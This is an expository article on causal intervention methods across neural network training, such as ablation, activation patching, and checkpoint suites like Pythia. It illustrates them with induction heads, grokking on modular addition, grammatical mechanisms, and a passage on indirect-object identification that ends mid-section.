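# Causal interventions across training: finding when and how a neural network's mechanisms form

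## What intervening on a network during training can show that learning curves cannot

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps meant to reduce the network's error on examples, and nobody specifies in advance what computation they should end up performing. Causal intervention across training is a set of experimental methods for finding how that computation came about. Researchers disable, replace or hold fixed one part of the network at chosen points in training, or retrain it on altered data, and measure the effect. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues, and most of the models are small by present standards.

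### What a learning curve records

A learning curve, the usual record of training, plots a measure of performance against training steps. For a language model, the measure is normally the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next in the text. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a model that gives "sugar" a high probability has a low loss. Each point on the curve averages the loss over thousands of contexts.

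Learning curves can show how a network's predictions change during training without anyone examining its internals. In a 2024 study that Trott summarises, Chang and colleagues compared models of about 124 million weights, at successive stages of training, with n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. The networks' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, then to counts of word pairs, then of triples, and so on up to sequences of five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes behavioural tests as fast, inexpensive and easy to run at scale, since they require only running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. Researchers can also run these tests without first guessing which part of the network matters, a guess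 they must make before intervening on any part.

A learning curve does not show how a network computes its answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With the same training examples, small changes in the settings or the starting weights led to quite different algorithms. Some networks learned a procedure called the Clock, which treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. Others learned a less intuitive procedure, called the Pizza, and some ran several procedures in parallel. Any of these can solve the task, so high accuracy does not distinguish them.

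Learning curves can also mislead about timing. A mechanism can grow while accuracy stays flat, as happens in modular addition. Barez and colleagues report a similar pattern for factual knowledge, where Zucchet and colleagues saw the circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before performance improved. In some other controlled experiments, many components strengthened gradually, and their combined contributions produced a sudden jump in performance. There may therefore be no single component that changed as abruptly as the curve.

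Two changes can also coincide during training without one causing the other. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 language models during training. In models with more than one layer, components called induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The induction heads may have caused the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues note that the models may instead have acquired something more general at that moment, such as a way to combine the work of successive layers, which led to both changes. They add that they had measurements from only 15 points in training for their large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising. More frequent measurements would date the two changes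 more precisely, but finding out whether one depends on the other requires altering one and measuring the effect on the other.

### The parts of a transformer, and one circuit

Nearly all the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of it that most later work adopts. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding. This list is the start of a running total at that position in the text, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it:

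stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. When a key matches the query well, the head gives that earlier position a large weight and copies information from it into the current position's stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms what the stream already contains at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Many experiments measure the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

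Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or change a single term and let the rest of the computation continue. A component is any part that can be removed or changed this way: a head, a layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the values the network computes as it runs). A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers repeat the same experiment at many stages of training.

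The circuit that researchers have studied most completes repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and A appears again later, the model should predict that B comes next.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one step back and copies information about A into B's stream. That stream now contains both "this is B" and "A came just before".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches any position whose stream contains "A came just before".
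3. The key at B matches, so the induction head attends to B and copies B's identity into the stream at the second A.
4. This addition raises the logit of B, and the model predicts B.

One ordinary attention layer cannot do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at first, so a query at the second A has nothing to match at B until an earlier layer supplies shared information. Two attention layers with one head each are enough, without any MLP layers.

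The rule holds whatever tokens A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help. On ordinary text, after induction heads had formed, their models were better at predicting the ending "leys" in a later mention of the Dursleys in the first paragraph of Harry Potter. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

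In-context learning is a model's wider ability to improve at a task using information in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The gap was under 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) before induction heads formed and about 0.4 afterwards. How much of that gain comes from the induction heads is a causal question, and "causal" can mean several things here.

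### Three causal questions

Researchers need separate comparisons to learn what a component does at a given checkpoint, what it contributed to the network's later development, and which training examples gave rise to it.

**Role at a checkpoint.** Let M be a score for some behaviour, for instance the logit difference averaged over many prompts, and let C be the component. Then

role of C at step t = M(network at step t) − M(network at step t with C replaced)

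Barez and colleagues give this measure for a finished network, but here the researcher applies it to each checkpoint. If replacing C lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5, the role of C at that step is 2.5.

The result depends on what replaces C. Ablation uses zero, an average or another uninformative value, while activation patching uses the activation that the same network computes on a different input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend patching, because the second input determines what the experiment tests. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", they suggest inserting activations from "The Louvre is in". This preserves what the two prompts share, such as being in English and being about a location, whereas setting the activations to zero would disturb those features too.

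Trott describes running such a test throughout training with Rivière, to study how models tell apart the senses of a word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a model of 14 million weights, two of the four heads in the third layer started attending from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model began to separate the senses. This was only a correlation, so they then ablated those two heads at every checkpoint. Early in training, this made no difference, as expected, because the model could not yet do the task. Later, it hurt performance more than ablating randomly chosen heads did. It never removed the ability entirely, least of all in larger models, where other heads did overlapping work.

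At a checkpoint, a component is necessary if corrupting it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if restoring it alone, in a run on a corrupted input, brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that neither property implies the other. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Some real networks resemble the second circuit because they have backup heads that become active when the main head is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Corrupting a component can therefore have a small effect even when the behaviour normally depends mostly on that component.

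The result of an ablation also depends on which paths the researcher cuts. In a two-layer network, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ablated the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output while keeping the second layer's activations unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.01 points, to 99.98%. The second layer's induction heads still had everything the first layer normally supplies, so the result rules out a direct contribution from the first layer but doesn't test its indirect contribution through the second. Because single tests are easy to misread, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining several: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler substitute for the circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally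 Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) applies such interventions to successive checkpoints to distinguish information that a network uses from information that it only contains.

**Role in formation.** Here the intervention takes place while the network is still learning:

role of C in formation = M(end of a normal run) − M(end of a run with C held fixed or suppressed from step a to step b)

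If C is re-enabled before training ends, the researcher tests both final networks with C active, and a gap between their results reflects what the rest of the network did or did not learn while C was disabled. If C stays disabled to the end, the gap also includes the effect of C's absence from the final network, and the researcher needs to separate the two effects.

C is necessary for formation if the ability fails to develop without it. This conclusion depends on the interval and the length of training, since an ability that is missing at step 10,000 may still develop later. C is sufficient if supplying it produces the ability in a set-up that would otherwise lack it. Olsson and colleagues came close to testing sufficiency when they changed the architecture so that a key could include information from the preceding token, which a previous-token head normally provides. With this change, one-layer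 models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop.

**Effect of data.** The third comparison concerns the component's own strength, S, and a set of training examples, E:

effect of E on C = S(C after training with E) − S(C after training without E)

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* offers a convenient S for an induction head. On the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where 0 is the label for A, S is the head's attention from the last A to 0 minus its attention from the last A to 1. The examples E are necessary if C stays weak without them, and sufficient if adding them to data that would not otherwise produce C makes C appear. Redundancy is a problem here, as it is inside the network. If a corpus contains a thousand other passages with the same repeated pattern, removing any one group of them changes little.

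"Without E" also needs a precise definition. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that later training examples have more influence on the final model. Retraining on reshuffled data therefore measures something different from keeping the actual order and estimating how each example affected this particular model. They criticize published work for often confusing the two.

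Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads. Ablating one in the final model can show that the behaviour needs it at that checkpoint, but does not support the stronger claim that its formation caused the capability to develop. Suppose C has a large role in the finished network. If it had been suppressed from the beginning, training might have built a substitute, and its measured role in formation would be near zero. Alternatively, suppose early learning relied on C and later training made it redundant. Ablating C at the end would then have no effect, although the network would have turned out differently without it. The data comparison is no more reliable, because examples can strengthen a component that the behaviour does not use, or support the behaviour through a different component.

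Studying finished networks gave researchers the wrong impression of neurons that respond to a single output class. These neurons once seemed promising for understanding how networks work. According to Biderman and colleagues, later experiments found that they damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues then explained them as a leftover of early training.

The comparisons also differ in how far one can trust a single result. A checkpoint test uses the same weights twice, so on a fixed set of prompts any change in the score comes from the replacement. The other two compare separate training runs, which diverge even without an intervention. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who restarted training several times from one checkpoint, changing only the random noise of the training procedure. Restarts from an early checkpoint could end in quite different solutions,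 while restarts from a later one tended to end in closely connected ones. Testing an intervention early in training therefore requires repeated runs, with and without it, to distinguish its effect from this noise. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute for large models. O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each to learn what filtering the data does, and such experiments are rare at that size.

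### How the approach developed

These methods combine two older lines of research. One studied what networks learn and in what order. In 2019, for instance, Saphra and Lopez traced how linguistic representations emerge. The other, mechanistic interpretability, reverse-engineered the computations of finished networks. Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit this way, in small models without MLP layers, and Olsson and colleagues then followed induction heads through training. Public checkpoints such as Pythia's, whose training data is also open, have since allowed people outside the large laboratories to do similar work. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a recent example, examines how a circuit already known in finished models developed, using separate interventions for separate causal questions.

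In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman and colleagues make the fullest current case for studying training. They object to treating a model as a finished object and patching its faults afterwards, and want researchers to ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before a run ends, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. They praise work on circuits but note that most of it examines one model at one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the results would hold for another starting seed.

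The paper also responds to the objections that engineering has advanced very well without such a theory, that networks are too complex or training too random for one, and that people who work on safety have harms to reduce now. Biderman and colleagues agree that engineering has succeeded and that short-term fixes are needed. But they argue that fixes made without understanding fail in ways nobody can foresee, and that sciences such as genetics and thermodynamics deal well with random processes.

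The paper's best example of prediction, though, is the scaling law, which forecasts a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. This success came from learning curves and required no knowledge of heads or circuits, so it supports the study of training in general much more than it supports intervention on components. The paper's evidence for intervention is narrower. For example, Chen and colleagues changed when a syntactic attention structure formed in a language model to confirm that the model's later gain in grammar depended on it.

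## Measuring a component's causal role at each checkpoint

To follow a component's role through training, a researcher makes five choices and then repeats one measurement.

1. Pick a training run with published checkpoints.
2. Pick the checkpoints to test.
3. Fix a score for the behaviour, such as the logit difference.
4. Pick the component.
5. Decide what will replace the component's output.
6. Run every checkpoint with and without the replacement, and plot the difference in score against training steps.

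The measurement takes little compute because it runs the model without updating its weights. Choosing how to measure is harder, because a method that works well on the finished model can give misleading results at an early checkpoint.

### The run and its checkpoints

Many studies use Pythia, a suite of language models built for research on training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Biderman and colleagues also published a script that rebuilds the original training batches, so anyone who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up the text used for training between them.

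A gap of a thousand steps between checkpoints covers about 2.1 billion tokens, which is a lot early in training. At Pythia's batch size, the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would run from about step 1,200 to 2,400, and only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it. Suppose a previous-token head forms at step 1,200 and an induction head at step 1,900. Both are absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, so the checkpoints can't show which formed first or whether either formed abruptly. They also can't reveal a structure that appears and disappears within one gap.

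The very early checkpoints matter too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked directions in the output weights of Pythia-1B across 32 checkpoints. About 24% of the directions grew early and then decayed, but that figure was only 0.02% when the analysis began at step 256 instead of step 0.

Other suites make different compromises:

| Suite | Models | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
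| Pythia | 70M to 12B weights | 154: doubling steps up to 512, then every 1,000 |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, ten runs per size | The same 154 steps in every run |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B and 7B | More than 500, every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, among other sizes | Several before step 1,000, including 150, 600 and 700 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Three training stages; in the first, none between steps 0 and 1,000 |
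| Instella-MoE | 16B, of which 2.8B are active per token | From every major stage, pretraining to reinforcement learning |

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers check whether a result holds beyond a single training run. It adds nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models, trained with different random seeds, which makes fifty runs including the originals. Training was mostly consistent, but two runs, both at 410 million weights, had spikes in their loss and ended as outliers in accuracy. Even among the normal runs, models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers from about step 10,000 onwards. The new seeds changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, so a difference between two of these runs cannot be attributed to either one alone. The attention head that does a particular job may also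 differ between runs, for example head 5 of layer 3 in one and another head in the next, so the researcher has to find the component afresh each time.

For larger models, *OLMo* (2024) provides tools for reproducing the full data order and inspecting the data at each step. The newest release in the table is Instella-MoE, from September 2026. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the release includes training code, data mixtures, and weights from each stage, which makes it suitable for studying how later training affects an existing mechanism.

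When a model is trained in several stages, the data changes abruptly from one stage to the next, which can greatly affect what the model can do. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7B model's first stage used 5.9 trillion tokens, and a second stage of about 100 billion more raised one of its benchmark scores from 23.5 to 59.8. A component whose role jumps at a stage boundary may be responding to the new data, and a plot that joins the stages into one unbroken axis would hide this. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists its Olmo 3 checkpoints separately for each stage and restarts the step count each time.

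Few studies test every checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined attention heads at all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-weight Pythia, but at only 20 checkpoints of the 410-million-weight one. A course page from the Bau Lab suggests 8 to 15 checkpoints at widening intervals, such as steps 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, which is a sensible first pass. The right spacing depends on the question. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which many skills emerge, using a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens. That interval is eight times as long as the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

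Retraining with denser saving is worthwhile when the first pass shows a change between two neighbouring checkpoints and the conclusion depends on what happened there. Retraining a small model takes modest compute. He and colleagues trained 31-million-weight models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order, and each run took about 21 hours on one graphics processor. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) ran a single training configuration several times with different saving intervals. Resuming a published run instead of starting again requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights, because the usual optimisers keep running averages of past updates. Either way, the new run should match the old one at the steps they share before anyone treats it as a more detailed record of the same event.

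### The score and the component

The score should use the same prompts at every checkpoint and be sensitive to small changes. Accuracy often misses them, and it can also exaggerate them. If the correct answer's logit overtakes the wrong one's between two checkpoints, accuracy on that prompt goes from 0 to 1 however small the movement was. Barez and colleagues note that some reported jumps in ability disappear under a continuous measure and others remain, so a sudden change in accuracy needs checking against something like the logit difference.

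If ablating a component has no effect before the model can do the task, as in Trott and Rivière's early ablations, we learn little about the component. In the PolyPythias runs, models started to give non-random answers at around step 1,000. The score can even be negative. In one name-completion task, models first prefer the wrong name, and an ablation that raises the score at that stage may be removing the source of the error.

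Logit differences have a further problem early in training. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream, h, by a row of output weights for that token. Write w for the correct answer's row minus the wrong answer's row. The logit difference is then h · w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from a change in what the stream contains, and the second from a change in the output weights alone. He and colleagues found that Pythia's output weights reorganise most between about steps 500 and 1,600. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a simple classifier could tell from the stream, with almost perfect accuracy, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. If a researcher measured only the logit difference, a head that supplied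 this information would appear to have no role at that checkpoint.

He and colleagues suggest also reporting a classifier's accuracy, with its accuracy on the untrained network for comparison, and the model's score when it uses output weights from other checkpoints. Neither measurement is conclusive alone, because the classifier can detect information that the network does not use, and weights from another checkpoint may not fit. On Pythia-1B's streams at step 1,000, the final output weights raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but when the team rotated those weights to match the step-1,000 weights as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on the orientation of the final weights.

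Researchers should choose a component using one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. If they ablate each of Pythia-160M's 144 attention heads on the same hundred prompts and report the largest effect, the figure will be too high, because that head ranked first partly by chance. This bias is worst at early checkpoints, where the true effects are close to zero and the largest of 144 chance results can look like the beginning of a mechanism. Measuring the chosen head's effect on a second set of prompts removes the bias. He et al. used half of their sentences to choose the eight output directions that contributed most to subject–verb agreement. On the other half, removing those eight directions cut accuracy from 90% to 48.7%, while accuracy was 93.1% after removing random directions with similar properties.

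The choice of components to track also depends on which checkpoint is searched. Researchers usually identify important components in the finished model and trace them backwards. This favours components whose role grew and misses any that mattered earlier in training but had faded by the end. Because the heads that perform a task can change during training, it is safer to search at several checkpoints and track every component found.

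### What replaces the component's output

Each replacement tests something slightly different. For example, an induction head might process a text in which A B appears and A later appears again.

Zero ablation removes the head's output. It tests whether the rest of the network depends on anything from the head, including any contribution that is the same on every prompt. Later layers may have adapted to that constant contribution, in which case removing it harms performance even though it carries no information about A or B.

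Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the head's response to the particular prompt, so it better tests whether that response matters. The average may still be a value that no prompt produces. If a head always outputs one of two very different values, the average lies between them, and later layers receive an input they don't normally get. The choice of prompts also affects the result, because an average over repeated sequences preserves whatever those sequences have in common.

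Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random. The inserted value is one the head produces in normal use, but it carries information about the wrong prompt and may push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one. Results vary from draw to draw, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately. If the second text has A C in place of A B and is otherwise identical, patching tests whether the head carries the identity of the token to copy. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, and the reason to prefer it is stronger across training, because the researcher can keep the contrast between the two prompts constant while the network changes.

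Path patching tests a single connection. The researcher replaces the previous-token head's output only where the induction head reads it to form its keys, and every other component receives the original. If the model then stops predicting B, the induction head depended on that input. An ordinary ablation of the previous-token head would mix this effect with the head's other effects. Separating them is useful when comparing checkpoints, because a head's total effect can stay the same while its influence moves from one path to another.

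In a learned subspace intervention, an optimiser does part of the choosing. Information may lie along a direction that does not line up with any one neuron or head, so the researcher searches for a direction, a, that controls the behaviour. For a prompt b and a contrasting prompt s, the intervention changes the activation f(b) to

f(b) + (f(s) · a − f(b) · a) a

where a has length 1. This leaves the activation alone except along a, where it takes the value from s. In distributed alignment search, the researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a to make the model give the answer that belongs to s.

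Researchers who repeat any of these interventions at every checkpoint should take averages and resampled values from the checkpoint they are testing. If they insert a head's mean output from the final model at step 1,000, it may disrupt the layers there whatever the head's role, because those layers developed around different activations, perhaps much smaller ones. For a learned direction, it is informative both to reuse the final model's direction and to train a new one at each checkpoint. Reusing the final direction at an early checkpoint tests whether the final representation already works there. Training a new one tests whether any direction works, which is a much weaker requirement.

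Prompt pairs can also be unsuitable for early checkpoints. Researchers tend to choose pairs that the finished model answers correctly, but an early checkpoint may not yet distinguish the two prompts at all, so patching between them has no effect. That result is correct for the behaviour, but the head may already be active on simpler text.

The type of intervention can change the conclusion about how layers specialise during training. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two tests of whether a pair of layers is equivalent, using Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. One test copies one layer's weights over the other's, so the same computation runs twice. The other swaps the two layers, so both still run but in the opposite order. The gap between the two results grew from initialisation to the end of training.

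### Comparing effects at different checkpoints

After measuring a component's effect at each checkpoint, the researcher has to decide whether its role has grown. In a hypothetical example, ablating the component lowers the logit difference from 0.2 to 0.1 at an early checkpoint and from 4.0 to 3.0 at a late one. The drop is ten times larger at the late checkpoint, but it is a smaller share of the logit difference (25% rather than 50%).

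| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Logit difference, component ablated | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Raw effect | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of the intact score | 50% | 25% |
| Fall in the probability of the correct answer | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |

The raw effect, which is the amount of score lost without the component, grew tenfold. The share, which is the fraction of the model's current ability that depends on the component, halved because the score without the component rose thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3.0. The last row shows how much removing the component changes the model's probability of choosing the correct answer. It treats the task as a choice between only two answers, where a logit difference of d gives the correct one a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). By this measure, the component's role hardly changed. All three measures correctly describe the same two experiments,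 so a statement that a component "became more important" needs to specify the measure.

Shares are unreliable when the intact score is near zero. If the early score of 0.2 is uncertain by 0.1 either way, a raw effect of 0.1 could be 33% to 100% of it. A share of a negative score has no useful meaning. The shares of different components also don't have to add up to 100%, because backup heads can hide one another's contributions. Any percentage is therefore best reported with the intact score and the raw effect.

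None of these measures accounts for the size of the disturbance, which can change during training. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, give the best evidence that this matters. They skipped one layer at a time in six runs of Pythia-160M and recorded how often the model's top prediction changed. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the average rose from 29.0% to 36.9%, with an increase in every run. This looks like a growing dependence on each layer.

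But the layers' contribution, which the ablation removed, also grew, from 39% to 59% of the size of the residual stream. To separate the two changes, Tao and colleagues rescaled the disturbance so that it had the same relative size at both checkpoints. They measured its effect as the distance between the model's probabilities with and without the disturbance. Without rescaling, this distance grew from 0.072 to 0.122. After rescaling, it fell slightly, from 0.0290 to 0.0264, with declines in five of the six runs. So the later layers had not, on average, become more sensitive to a disturbance of a given size. The smallest disturbances, however, had a slightly larger effect at the end of training than at the start.

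In OLMo 2 7B, by contrast, the relative size of what the ablation removed stayed at 39%, and the effect without rescaling fell from 0.023 to 0.018. This is a single run, and the two model families differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why their results differ. But it does rule out a single correction for every model, so researchers need to measure the size of the disturbance each time.

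The ranking of layers by importance was more stable than the sizes of their effects. Across five published training runs, the median rank correlation was 0.91 between one checkpoint and the next, and 0.68 between the first and last checkpoints tested. A claim that one layer matters more than another is therefore safer than a claim that a layer matters twice as much as it used to. However, these tests removed whole layers, and the rankings may not be as stable for single heads.

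### Gradual change behind sudden generalisation

The best-known use of repeated ablation concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but handles new ones only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. They trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

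They first worked out what the finished network computes. It uses the Clock procedure, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in terms of rotations. In more detail:

1. For a few frequencies k, it turns the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, which it stores as sines and cosines.
2. It combines these with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and so obtains the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
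3. It gives each possible answer c a logit that depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. With several frequencies, different wrong answers come close to the correct answer's score at each frequency, and only the correct answer scores highest on all of them.

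The network uses a handful of key frequencies for this algorithm and spreads its memorised information about individual training pairs over the other frequencies. Removing either group therefore ablates one of the two solutions. Nanda and colleagues repeated both ablations throughout training.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the key ones. It measures how well the general algorithm would perform by itself. During the plateau, test loss stays high because the memorised solution adds noise on test examples, which obscures the half-formed general solution. Restricted loss excludes that noise, so it falls steadily over the same period.

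Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. Early in training, this ablation does little harm because memorisation is enough for these pairs. The excluded loss then rises gradually as the network relies more on the general algorithm. The ordinary training loss stays close to zero throughout, so the excluded loss approximately measures the general circuit's role at each checkpoint.

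Together the two measures divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the general circuit while memorisation still dominates its answers to new pairs, and finally discards the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, places the sudden improvement in the last phase. The components responsible for it already exist by then, and the test loss drops abruptly because the memorised solution stops interfering with them.

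Later work has supported the idea of two competing solutions. Varma and colleagues, as described by Barez and colleagues, explained grokking by a difference in how efficient the two circuits are under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They used this account to predict two new effects, and then observed both. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if it continues training on too little data, and a network trained on an amount of data near that threshold can generalise only partly. Liu and colleagues could cause or prevent grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights, so the long delay looks more like a product of the set-up than a necessary stage of learning.

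Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. The measures therefore track progress towards the final solution, and could miss a different algorithm that the network used for a while and then dropped. Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn different procedures, so researchers must analyse each new network before they can define such a measure for it. Language models pose a bigger difficulty because they train on far more data, with few repetitions. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking carry over to them. The technique of ablating a competing mechanism to reveal one that it hides does carry over.

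### Two grammatical mechanisms in Pythia-1B

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied learned subspace interventions to language model checkpoints. They built 29 grammatical tasks from pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and call for different next words. For every layer and each main position in the sentence, they used 400 sentence pairs to find a direction in the activations. They then measured on 100 other pairs how much changing the activation along that direction shifted the odds from one answer to the other. Large effects show where the model carries the feature on its way to the prediction.

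Their first case study concerns the word "any", which usually needs a negative earlier in the sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", while the same sentence beginning with "The" calls for "some". In the finished Pythia-1B, information about the negative passes from the first word to "that" in early layers, then to "has" in middle layers, and finally to "landed", where the model makes its prediction. The route grew in steps:

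- At step 1,000, the effect appeared at the opening word in all but the last layer, and at the main verb, "landed".
- At step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and the effect at the opening word had retreated to the early ones.
- At step 3,000, "that" had joined as a further stop.

The second case involves a gap left by a question word. "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" needs an object such as "him". If "who" replaces "that", the sentence can end there, because "who" already fills the role. The model took longer to learn this. At step 2,000, the mechanism included the position of "that" or "who", the word "the" straight after it, and the final word. The main verb, "forged", became part of it only after step 10,000. In both tasks, the model first moved information more or less directly to where it was needed, and later added intermediate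 positions.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms develop in discrete stages. The order in which the stops appear is well supported, since a second method, which takes its directions from simple classifiers, identified largely the same positions as most important. The evidence that the stages are discrete is weaker, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000 or between 2,000 and 3,000, and steady growth over a thousand steps would look the same as a jump. The study also covered only one training run, and PolyPythias has no models of this size that could be used to repeat it.

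Their warning about the method has held up better. Distributed alignment search found causal effects at every checkpoint, including step 0, when the weights were random and no grammatical mechanism could exist. Wu and colleagues had earlier found the same in an untrained model. The search trains on the model's outputs, so even in a random network it can find some direction that pushes the output towards the desired word. Changing the activation along that direction does change the answer, but this is no evidence that the network had learned to use it.

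To estimate how much of an effect comes from the search itself, Arora and colleagues also ran it on an arbitrary task, with the same sentences but with "dog" and "give" in place of the two correct answers. They then subtracted the effect on this task from the effect on the real one. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, averaged over all 29 tasks, the learned directions had an effect of 10.7 on a log-odds scale, against 3.7 for the classifiers' directions. After the subtraction, the learned directions had the smaller effect, 3.3 against 4.2. Their plots of the two mechanisms over training omit this subtraction, so the effect sizes at early checkpoints are less trustworthy than the pattern of positions. A researcher using a learned intervention now would run both controls, the untrained network and the arbitrary task, at every place tested, and repeat the arbitrary task at each checkpoint.

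Later research agrees with the general timing. van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who saw several kinds of circuit emerge between about steps 1,000 and 5,000 in Pythia models of different sizes. But He and colleagues later found that Pythia's output weights are still reorganising at step 1,000, when the first stage of the "any" mechanism appears. Arora and colleagues measured their effects through those weights, so part of the negative's route through the sentence may have existed earlier, before the model could turn it into a preference for "any".

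## A full example: why language models first prefer the wrong name

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In the fully trained GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that carry the candidate names to the end of the sentence, and others that lower the score of the name that has appeared twice. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin traced how this ability develops in Pythia models. They set out to explain why the models do worse than guessing for part of training.

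### A dip hidden by a falling loss

The logit difference for each prompt is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which this difference is positive, so guessing would give 50%. Pythia-160M starts near 50%, falls to its lowest point, the floor, of 31.7% at step 2,000, and later climbs to nearly 100%. Its average logit difference is −0.753 at the floor and +3.790 at the end of training. The drop in accuracy doesn't show up in the model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text, which falls steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

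During the dip, the model favours the wrong name over the correct one but rarely ranks either first. At the lowest point, it gives the repeated, incorrect name a probability of about 2.4% and the correct name about 1.2%, and its top choice is neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

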